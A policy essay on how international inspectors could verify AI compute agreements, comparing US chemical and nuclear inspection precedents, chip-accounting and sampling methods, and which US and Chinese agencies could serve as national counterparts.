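Inspectors may not examine some kinds of data, including financial, pricing, personnel and research data, unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it. The research exception suits a chemical factory, where research is usually separate from production, but it would cause trouble at an AI company, whose lawyers could argue that the log of a training run is research data. If an AI agreement depends on inspecting such logs, the law implementing it would have to say explicitly that inspectors can see them.

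If the inspectors ask to see another building, the host team leader decides whether the request is reasonable. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns that the government will not treat business information as confidential unless the company has identified it. BIS then helps the company black out irrelevant parts of records, cover equipment or plan a route that avoids a sensitive area. Companies can sometimes protect even information relevant to the inspection if they offer the inspectors another way to settle the question.

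Sampling is the most delicate part of an inspection. The factory must provide a sample if the convention requires one, but it chooses who takes it. The sample may be analyzed only for undeclared chemicals on the convention's schedules, unless both sides agree to a wider analysis. BIS has prepared software that hides other results from the inspectors. American law forbids sending the sample to any laboratory abroad, so the OPCW cannot have its usual foreign laboratories check the result. By early 2006 this had hardly mattered in practice, because the OPCW had taken samples on only two industry inspections anywhere, neither of them in the United States.

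When the inspectors finish, they show their preliminary findings to the host team and the factory, and the three sides have 24 hours to clear up any misunderstandings. The leaders of both teams sign the findings. The OPCW sends a final report about two weeks after its team gets home, and the factory has at least seven working days to comment on it. BIS then writes to the factory about anything it has to fix, such as an incorrect declaration. The factory reports its costs within 90 days. Up to 2006, these costs averaged about $24,000, 55 per cent less than BIS had expected.

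If a secret leaks anyway, the company can sue the US government for compensation. The government must then impose sanctions for at least ten years on any inspector whose actions made the government liable. It must also sanction a foreign government that knowingly encouraged such a leak, although the president can waive this on security grounds. Few inspectorates could reassure AI companies as much on their own.

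### Technology that inspectors may see

BIS removed most of the deemed-export obstacle to chemical inspections with a licence exception called GOV, which is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The exception covers controlled technology connected with an inspection site, including what inspectors learn by looking at equipment or talking to staff. It applies only if the inspectors strictly protect business secrets. It excludes samples and, for all but certain allied countries, military items.

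BIS could write a similar clause for AI inspectors, and would need to base it on the chemical clause. The nuclear clause covers goods and software sent to the IAEA for safeguards work, but not technology that inspectors come across during a visit.

The State Department administers separate rules for weapons technology. Those rules have no general exception for the OPCW, so its inspectors can see such technology only if the government specifically authorises it. The State Department, which is the OPCW's contact in Washington, therefore has a stricter rule than the export-control agency. Although weapons technology is more sensitive, this difference hardly supports the idea that secrecy comes from having export controllers in charge.

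### Who can refuse an inspection

Under section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may deny any request for a chemical inspection if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The denial must also be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but this is a weak limit because the president applies it. The president can also reject an individual inspector, and no court may review that decision.

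The convention gives its members no general right to turn inspectors away on security grounds. A president who used section 6727 could therefore break the treaty while obeying American law. The nuclear exclusion avoids this conflict because it is part of the agreement with the IAEA.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any location, declared or not. The OPCW must give at least 12 hours' notice before its team reaches the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention*, an early version of the rules issued before the bureau was renamed BIS. If the owner of an American site refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which a judge can issue only with probable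 cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard. If China asked inspectors to look for undeclared AI chips in a Nevada warehouse with unusually large cooling units, the US government might want to let them in but fail to persuade a judge. A compute authority would face the same constitutional limits as BIS, although Congress could make entry easier by requiring every large data centre to hold a licence that includes consent to inspection. The chemical procedure offers little guidance because no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection.

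### Comparing the two agencies

Neither agency does the whole job of a national counterpart.

| | IAEA at NRC-licensed plants | OPCW at private chemical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | The Energy Department's database receives operators' figures; the NRC reviews and submits them | BIS |
| Who filters them | Several departments exclude sites; the NRC decides on sensitive documents | BIS protects business secrets; the State Department controls weapons technology |
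| Who escorts inspectors | The NRC | BIS, with an FBI agent |
| Who can refuse | The government, by keeping a plant off the list | The president; an owner can only force BIS to get a warrant |

The State Department is the formal channel for both nuclear and chemical inspections, and officials above the agency make the biggest security decisions. Moving AI inspections from BIS to a civilian regulator would not change who makes those decisions. The NRC is independent of the nuclear industry and has long experience with plants, but that does not entitle it to show the IAEA a site that other departments want to hide.

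BIS's record also refutes the strongest version of the objection, that an export-control agency cannot send site-level data to an international inspectorate. By 2006, BIS had sent such data thousands of times to the OPCW, whose 178 member states then included China, Russia and Iran as well as American allies.

BIS may withhold its export licence files from inspectors, but the U.S. Code requires the government to pass chemical declarations on to the OPCW. BIS treats these two sets of company secrets differently because Congress wrote different laws for them. Comparing them is more informative than comparing BIS with the NRC, because the same agency handles both. As written, the law may even give the NRC more freedom to withhold a design document from the IAEA than it gives BIS to withhold a chemical declaration from the OPCW.

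By February 2006, 86 per cent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members had set up a national authority, but only 35 per cent had adopted all the laws and administrative measures they needed. Many governments evidently found it easier to name an office than to give it powers. A new compute authority could also lack the powers it needs if it doesn't have a good statute.

So the mandate seems to matter more than the type of agency. But both the NRC and BIS had clear legal duties towards inspectors, so neither case shows what a civilian regulator would do without such duties. It might share information more willingly than BIS would in the same position.

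Supporters of a separate authority can also point to BIS's chemical work. According to its 2006 review, BIS compares declarations and inspection results with export licences every year to check that companies have obeyed both the chemical and export rules. The Commerce Department can also suspend a company's export privileges under the chemical law. Combining treaty work with export control in this way makes sense for chemicals, where both serve to keep weapons from spreading, but it lends some support to the worry that AI companies would be less candid with BIS.

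### Why AI clusters would be harder

Chemical inspections were a fairly easy test of BIS's willingness to cooperate with inspectors. The United States had already promised to destroy its chemical weapons, and an ink factory in Ohio gave it no military advantage worth hiding. By contrast, BIS is trying to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI models, so its staff might be much more reluctant to show inspectors the largest American clusters. Congress could still pass a law compelling them to, but senators who accepted inspections of chemical plants might well reject inspections of the country's most valuable AI companies.

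The nuclear arrangement is a weak precedent for another reason. The United States can leave its weapons sites off the Eligible Facilities List without undermining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty allows it to have nuclear weapons. Under a limit on AI training, however, an excluded data centre could be used for training that the agreement forbids.

The loophole would not have to be large. Suppose that the parties banned training runs above 10^26 operations, and that the United States declared every cluster except a few defence sites with 300,000 H100s between them. If those sites worked together at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could reach the limit in less than ten days:

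10^26 ÷ (300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 830,000 seconds

China would want the same exclusion, and each side would have to take the other's word for what happened inside the excluded sites. The phrase "direct national security significance" would be too loose for an AI agreement, because a government could plausibly apply it to any leading AI company that works for its armed forces.

An agreement could instead cap the number of chips at excluded sites. With 10,000 H100s at the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than nine months, which might be slow enough for the other side to accept. But someone would have to confirm that an excluded site held 10,000 chips and not 100,000, and neither the NRC nor BIS has ever had to prove anything similar about a building that inspectors may not enter.

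## What inspectors would need to know about AI chips

An inspectorate checking a cap on the number of AI chips would need to know far fewer secrets than one checking how companies train their models. The objection that an export-control agency cannot share its data is therefore weaker for a chip cap than for rules on training.

A state has to open up to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but it may believe that doing so makes it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

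### Five kinds of data, from least to most revealing

| Data | What it can prove | Who would hold it | How a state could share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip total | Whether the country is under a cap, if the total is honest | National authority | Whole |
| Sites and chips at each | Whether declared chips are where the state says | Operators and national authority | Whole, in confidence |
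| Power use and utilisation | Roughly how much computing a site did | Operators and electricity suppliers | In summary, while raw logs stay on site |
| Customers and type of work | Who used the chips, and whether for training | Cloud companies | In summary, with managed access to individual records |
| Code and model weights | What a developer trained, and how | Developers | Only through managed access |

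A government would protect little by withholding its total number of AI chips from inspectors, because national totals are hardly secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

A list of sites is more sensitive, and one worry is that it would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Some of the biggest AI sites are also publicly known already. Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips.

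A government that still thought the addresses too sensitive could share less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that report their own location, perhaps only to within a general area. The chip answers a message from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors could confirm that a chip was still in Texas without learning which building it was in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, though export-control officials don't use it yet. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

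A site's monthly electricity bill also reveals little, but minute-by-minute logs might show a competitor when a company began its next big training run and how efficient it was. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors read the logs of their measuring devices on site while the owner watches.

Customer records matter because a developer can split a forbidden training run into small jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. A national authority could look for this by comparing cloud companies' records to find customers who are really the same customer, then send the inspectorate only the combined totals. Inspectors would still need to see some individual records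 to check whether the authority had matched them honestly.

Code and model weights are the most dangerous to share, whether or not export controls apply to them. Anyone who steals the weights has the finished model, so neither the authority nor the inspectorate should keep a copy of them.

Not every agreement needs all five kinds. For a cap on how many chips someone may own, Baker and colleagues would ask only for declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters, since how the chips are used doesn't matter. To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors also need to know how operators use their chips. If the rule concerns what a model can do, someone has to test the model. So an agency that could share only site lists could still be the national counterpart for a chip cap or a simple reporting duty, but not for a ban on large training runs.

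### Why hardware inventories scored low

The IAEA already uses the nuclear version of a site list, the physical inventory listing, which itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and rated each by technical difficulty, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon they could start.

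Among the tools Krawec discusses, a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI scored high because researchers could build one without permission. The IAEA runs a similar database that collects new material twice a day for its analysts to check. Voluntary reporting by AI developers scored in the middle. Developers already publish documents about the abilities and risks of their new models, but they could stop.

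A hardware inventory report would list the chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems in a data centre, and the company would submit it in confidence. Krawec finds the idea sound but gives it a low score because no central body exists that could make companies take part.

That judgement is about institutions, not about counting chips. A national authority with legal powers over companies would remove much of the obstacle, and it could start collecting inventories before an international inspectorate existed. BIS already does this on a small scale. Avellar and Grunewald note that the foreign data centres it has pre-approved must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other buyers, BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many are on site today.

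An inventory for verifying a limit on AI training could be shorter than Krawec's. The number and type of chips matter most, while details of cooling and networking equipment would mainly help inspectors spot a false count. Krawec recommends this kind of cross-checking more generally, including against open sources, as the IAEA does.

### A national chip account

Suppose a state joins an agreement and opens its account with 1,000,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. All the figures in this example are invented. Over the next year the country adds 400,000 chips, exports 50,000 and retires 30,000. The sum works like the material balance for plutonium:

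1,000,000 + 400,000 − 50,000 − 30,000 = 1,320,000

The authority then counts what is actually there and finds 1,312,000 chips. It is missing 8,000, or about 0.6 per cent.

If a count finds 8,000 fewer chips than the records list, either the records are wrong or the chips are somewhere else. Measurement error cannot explain the gap, although it might if the material were plutonium powder. The most likely causes are routine, such as a shipment stuck in a customs warehouse or a data centre that threw out broken chips without reporting it. If the authority has serial numbers, it can identify the missing chips and ask their last known owner about them.

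But suppose somebody took them and ran them in secret for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak speed:

8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Whether this breaks an agreement depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals that set a numerical threshold for a ban, one at 10^25 operations and two at 10^27.

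| Proposed ban | Time for the 8,000 missing chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.6 days | about 320 |
| 10^25 | 36 days | about 3,200 |
| 10^27 | almost 10 years | about 320,000 |

If a ban applied only to training above 10^27 FLOP, an authority could lose track of 8,000 chips without much danger, because a cheat would need about a quarter of the country's stock. With the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a cheat would need only one chip in every 4,000. Scher and colleagues therefore want any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a lower training limit would require the authority to collect and share more data, including records on many universities and fairly small firms.

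The calculation assumes that the missing chips can work together. Training is harder when the chips are scattered over many buildings, but Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will learn to train this way with little loss of efficiency.

A false opening figure would be harder to discover than a gap. If the state started with 1,100,000 chips but declared 1,000,000, its later sums could still balance with 100,000 chips missing from the account. Inspectors would have to compare the opening declaration with chip companies' sales records, which are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not linked to a particular company, but that around a million worldwide might remain unexplained.

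### What 300 random checks can find

No inspectorate could examine 1.3 million chips every year, but it can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose the state in the example had hidden the gap by reporting that all 1,320,000 chips were present. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from the state's list and ask to see those chips. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

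P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the country's stock, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. With the 0.6 per cent gap in the example, 300 checks would have about an 84 per cent chance, and inspectors would need about 500 checks for a 95 per cent chance. If only 320 chips were missing, enough to break a ban at 10^24, inspectors would need more than 12,000 checks.

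Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, from every site on the list, and give little notice. Otherwise the state could move chips to wherever the inspectors were going next. One missing chip proves little, since it may be away for repair, but it would justify a fuller count at that site.

Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips are real. In the Super Micro smuggling case, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers stood in for the machines that had gone to China. An inspector who only counted stickers would not have noticed that the real servers were missing. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and confirm the identity of the people showing them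 around.

Random checks cannot find a chip that was never on the list. They also say nothing about what the listed chips have been doing.

### Accounting for what the chips did

The 1,312,000 chips that the state did find could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is more than any of the proposed bans allows in a single training run, and the state could do it all in declared buildings. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that developers use the same hardware to train a model for social benefit as for criminal misuse. The difference is in the code and data, which nobody can see by looking at a chip.

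Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much work a site's chips did and compare it with the work the operator can explain. If nearly all of the work has an honest explanation, too little is left for a large secret training run.

One way to do this is in chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies already bill their customers. An electricity meter on each server can show when its chips were active. The operator declares its training runs, and inspectors convert the declared operations into chip-hours:

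chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineers' skill. Inspectors have to assume a high figure, because an operator who could claim a low one could secretly use the spare chip time.

This can make an honest company look guilty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company runs 11,000 chips for 30 days (7.9 million chip-hours) on a single declared training run of 10^25 operations, at 35 per cent utilisation. The inspectors assume 50 per cent, which good engineers often reach in training. At that rate the run should have taken only 5.6 million chip-hours, so 2.4 million look unexplained. A secret project could have used them to perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times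 the lowest threshold proposed for a ban. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such companies run their chips more efficiently, but a company might not want foreigners to improve its code.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. This is also difficult, because chips often repeat a calculation when that is faster than fetching the earlier result from memory, and the repeats use power without adding to the declared total. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, though a cheat might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

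All these methods depend on the declared runs being real. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer records the whole training process, including the data and settings. Inspectors pick chips at random and use computers that both sides trust to check whether the recorded process would have produced the snapshots. They could work largely with hashes, short digital fingerprints that identify a file without revealing its contents. Many older chips lack the security features that the scheme needs.

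Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that requires no access to code. An operator could group its chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between sets. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little communication, but they would be poor at training a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch the site. A government worried about secrecy might find it easier to give up some flexibility than to share its companies' logs.

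### Baker and colleagues' six layers

No single method is reliable enough for governments that expect each other to cheat, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

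Each complete layer would cover every check that the agreement needs, from the accuracy of declarations to the search for hidden clusters, because a cheat only has to get past the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95 per cent of the time but a hidden site only 20 per cent of the time, a sensible cheat would hide a site, and raising the detection rate for false records to 99 per cent would achieve almost nothing.

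Features built into chips could give inspectors the most information about what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these features are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A flaw in the hardware could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. External devices would be easier to add to existing chips, but they would give inspectors less precise information.

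Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews sooner than other ways of verifying an agreement. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model, any of whom might report a violation. However, a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI systems are taking over more of the work.

Interviewing personnel could also help protect secrets, because inspectors can limit an interview to agreed questions. An engineer might confirm the size of a training run without explaining how it worked.

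To check code and weights, Baker and colleagues would use a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectorate would supply the machines and make sure nobody had altered them, while the inspected state would control what left the building. The cluster would take in a company's model and training records and, in the strictest version, output only a yes or no. Harack and colleagues propose something similar, a data centre that both sides have verified.

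This would answer much of the secrecy objection, because inspectors could check the most sensitive data without reading them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a small version in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Rival governments would need much stronger security, because each would expect the other to attack the system.

### Which methods are ready

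Domestic regulators can already do much of what they need. Ansari assesses 20 methods of controlling AI through hardware and finds that domestic regulation works best with billing records, customer identity checks, software that recognises training jobs, and licensing. Most of these methods are available now or need only ordinary engineering, and they suit a regulator that can punish companies for lying.

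A treaty body would deal with governments, which can take chips apart in a laboratory. For this case, Ansari recommends meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training, tamper-resistant processors that monitor the chips, hardware off-switches, physical inspections and controls on chip factories. Only the inspections and some of the factory controls are ready. Ansari cites estimates that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips.

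Software that recognises training may suit a national regulator but not international inspectors. In tests it identified training jobs 95 per cent of the time, but the users were not trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Ansari doesn't expect any chip to resist every attack by a government and aims instead for hardware that shows signs of tampering.

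Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart argue that, until then, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. That access would make secrets harder to protect. In the early years of an agreement, inspectors might have to watch the machines and read the records themselves, because nobody would have built devices that could do so confidentially. A national authority that could share only summaries would be least useful during those years.

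Koopmanschap and Barten sort the methods by the problem they solve: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two problems to remain manageable because inspectors can switch off a site they cannot verify and few companies make advanced chips. Finding hidden sites is the hardest problem, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller.

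A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

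The 8,000 missing chips in the example would use about 8 megawatts, just below the size the program could reliably find. Inspectors would probably learn about them from the gap in the state's accounts, if the state reported it, or from an informant.

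## How far inspectors should rely on a national authority

A national authority could hand over all its records and still not convince anyone in a rival government, because the government under suspicion controls the authority.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements differ in how much inspectors rely on the national authority. Under certification, an international body judges whether a country regulates AI properly and leaves the regulation itself to that country. Under audited accounts, inspectors check the country's own figures, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Under direct monitoring, inspectors monitor the chips themselves.

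One way to compare them is to imagine that a government deliberately left a data centre with 30,000 H100s off its register. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Similarly, ports turn away ships from countries that fall short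 of shipping standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts weak ones on a "grey" or "black" list.

In one version of the AI scheme, each country would have to license models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Data centres would account for every chip they bought. The two thresholds fit together fairly well, since 1,000 H100s need about a month to perform 10^24 operations:

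10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Belfield would also tie chip imports to certification. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each country to write these trade rules into its own law before it can be certified. Violators would then be punished unless governments acted to prevent it.

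The main attraction of relying on national regulators is secrecy. They would deal with the companies, so international officials would not need to see how the leading developers train their models. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies instead.

Certification requires the most from a national body, which needs the staff and powers of a full regulator. The body also has to be honest, because nobody else routinely checks the companies. Auditors who visited the country with the hidden data centre would find sensible laws, trained staff and a tidy register, and would probably renew its certificate.

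International aviation oversight can rely on national regulators because no government wants its planes to crash, but a government might well want its leading AI company to break a training limit. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. Their proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military cluster.

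Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to a lift company's regular inspections. He said a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues cite this remark to explain why a country might invite international monitors, but it is also a good objection to certifying a superpower's own regulator. Certification could work for safety standards among countries that all want to regulate well, but it is too weak for a limit that rivals expect each other to break.

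### Checking the national accounts

The IAEA has to verify a state's accounts independently, so it can work with a national authority it does not fully trust. An AI inspectorate could do the same. The national AI authority would need powers like those of its nuclear equivalent but would not need to be independent of its own government.

But checks on the listed chips would not find the hidden data centre. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, whose secret nuclear sites became known after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Trager and colleagues, the IAEA then decided to consider intelligence from national governments, while keeping the ability to judge for itself whether it was true. It let only a few staff see the material and made them sign non-disclosure agreements.

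If a satellite image showed unexplained cooling equipment, an AI inspectorate could likewise ask the national authority what the building was, and then ask to see inside. Stalling would increase suspicion, so even a dishonest government would have some reason to give the authority competent staff and a good answer.

### Monitoring the chips directly

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI because it expects such AI to cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft agreement relies very little on trust. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

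States would accept continuous checks at every declared site. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present. If the technical body could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

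States would still need a national authority, because the draft gives them a lot to do. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where they exist. States must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips count until the technical body certifies their destruction. Somebody in each country has to order companies to comply, search sales records and call the police if a company hides its chips.

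The draft does not specify which agency that should be. It requires a domestic agency only for its restrictions on research, which cover work that would make AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. This agency would explain the restrictions to researchers, punish violations and contain accidental discoveries. A state could put the same agency in charge of the chip register or choose a different one.

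Existing agencies are much better placed to meet the 120-day deadline. BIS's 2024 plan to collect reports from at most 15 companies was still a proposal after four months. A new compute authority would barely have hired its staff in that time, and it would have to find even clusters small enough to belong to a university department.

The draft also changes the argument about secrecy, because the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The US government would therefore receive China's register, and nothing in the draft would stop it from reaching BIS. Chinese officials who feared that BIS might pick up hints about smuggled chips would have to assume that it had the whole register, and choosing a civilian counterpart in the United States would not reassure them.

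The parties would need a tip from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, followed by a challenge inspection, to find the hidden data centre. The suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory.

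A related draft from If Anyone Builds It avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve the inspection. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. A suspected state could not block an inspection alone, which would make the agreement stronger but harder for a great power to accept. With the MIRI veto, the other side could at least draw its own conclusions from a refusal.

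Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement could give inspectors a counterpart in Taipei without settling Taiwan's status.

### Whether China's regulators need independence

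Some proposals assume that a national AI regulator can resist pressure from politicians. ControlAI, for example, wants regulators to have substantial independence from political decisions. Critics reply that this is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation.

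Local officials are a separate problem because they gain from investment and growth, and so have reasons to protect a local AI company from Beijing. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

The pollution case suggests that strong central control can help when a company or province is deceiving Beijing. Such control doesn't help when Beijing itself is deceiving everyone else, and a nominally independent regulator is unlikely to stop that either.

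China's nuclear bodies show that inspectors can work without an independent counterpart. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which is attached to the industry ministry, controls nuclear material and represents China at the IAEA. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, regulates the safety of nuclear plants. Neither is independent of the Party, yet both work with the IAEA at the civilian plants that China has opened to inspection. The China Atomic Energy Authority also promotes nuclear power, although the IAEA advises separating the safeguards authority from anyone who promotes the industry. It supervises nuclear exports too, which is part of an export-control agency's work.

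China's experience with IAEA inspections is a useful precedent, but it was a fairly easy test. China chooses which plants to offer for inspection, so inspectors could hardly catch it doing anything forbidden. Its officials have learned to keep accounts of nuclear material and host foreign inspectors, but nobody has seen how they would behave if answering honestly exposed a violation by their own government.

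The regulator's lack of independence would be a serious weakness under certification, where the main evidence is the quality of the regulator. It matters much less when inspectors check the accounts or monitor the chips.

### Which Chinese body could answer for compute

No Chinese agency is the obvious counterpart for international inspectors. The roles in this table come mostly from the Asia Society's survey of China's AI bureaucracy, which did not cover whether these agencies could serve as counterparts for counting chips.

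| Body | What would help | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Influence over computing infrastructure and hardware standards | It promotes the industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans data centres and coordinates policy on chips | It is a planning body with little technical staff |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | It knows more about models than chips, and has close ties to propaganda officials |
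| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and joins trade talks | More powerful bodies can overrule it |
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in AI talks | It cannot direct the other ministries |

China's industry ministry looks like the best candidate, partly because the China Atomic Energy Authority is already attached to it. It could keep the register with help from the planning commission, while the Foreign Ministry handled the letters. Foreign governments would have to accept a counterpart that also promotes the AI industry, as they do in the nuclear case.

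Even a powerful agency might struggle to get the information. The planning commission oversees a National Data Administration, set up in 2023, which has tried to survey the data that Chinese companies hold. According to the Asia Society, companies reportedly resisted. Chips are easier to count than data, but companies with smuggled chips would have an extra reason to hide them.

The army would be the biggest gap in a civilian ministry's declarations. The Asia Society describes the army as working through a parallel channel, and says the commerce and foreign ministries lack the authority to make the military and security services comply. A civilian ministry could therefore sign a declaration in good faith that left out military clusters. Only the top leadership could order the army to report them.

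China also has an AI safety association, CnAISDA, which outsiders sometimes compare with national AI institutes. It is a network of universities and laboratories and does not test models itself. Its members could give a ministry technical help but could not make a company open its data centre.

The Asia Society hopes that talks with the United States will push both governments to decide who is responsible for what. A Chinese delegation led by the industry ministry would be a more promising sign for chip verification than one led by diplomats, who represented China at the Geneva talks in 2024.

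### An American authority under the president

A US compute authority would also have trouble passing a test of independence, because the president could replace its head at will. Political control has already affected CAISI, the American AI institute. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The Asia Society adds that in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order.

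A Chinese official could reasonably ask why anyone should believe a US compute regulator if it reported something the White House disliked. The United States can hardly insist that China's regulator be independent without facing the same demand.

Hiding a large data centre would probably still be harder in the United States. The government would need help from a private company, whose employees could talk to journalists or members of Congress. These outside pressures do somewhat more than the authority's legal status to make an American declaration credible. They would be weaker at a classified military site, where staff could go to prison for talking.

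American authorities also change with each administration. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president in 2025, which the Asia Society blames on the channel's lack of technical staff with real authority. An inspectorate needs a counterpart that will still answer its questions in ten years. Congress could help by writing the authority's duties into law, since a new president could replace its head but would need Congress to repeal the law.

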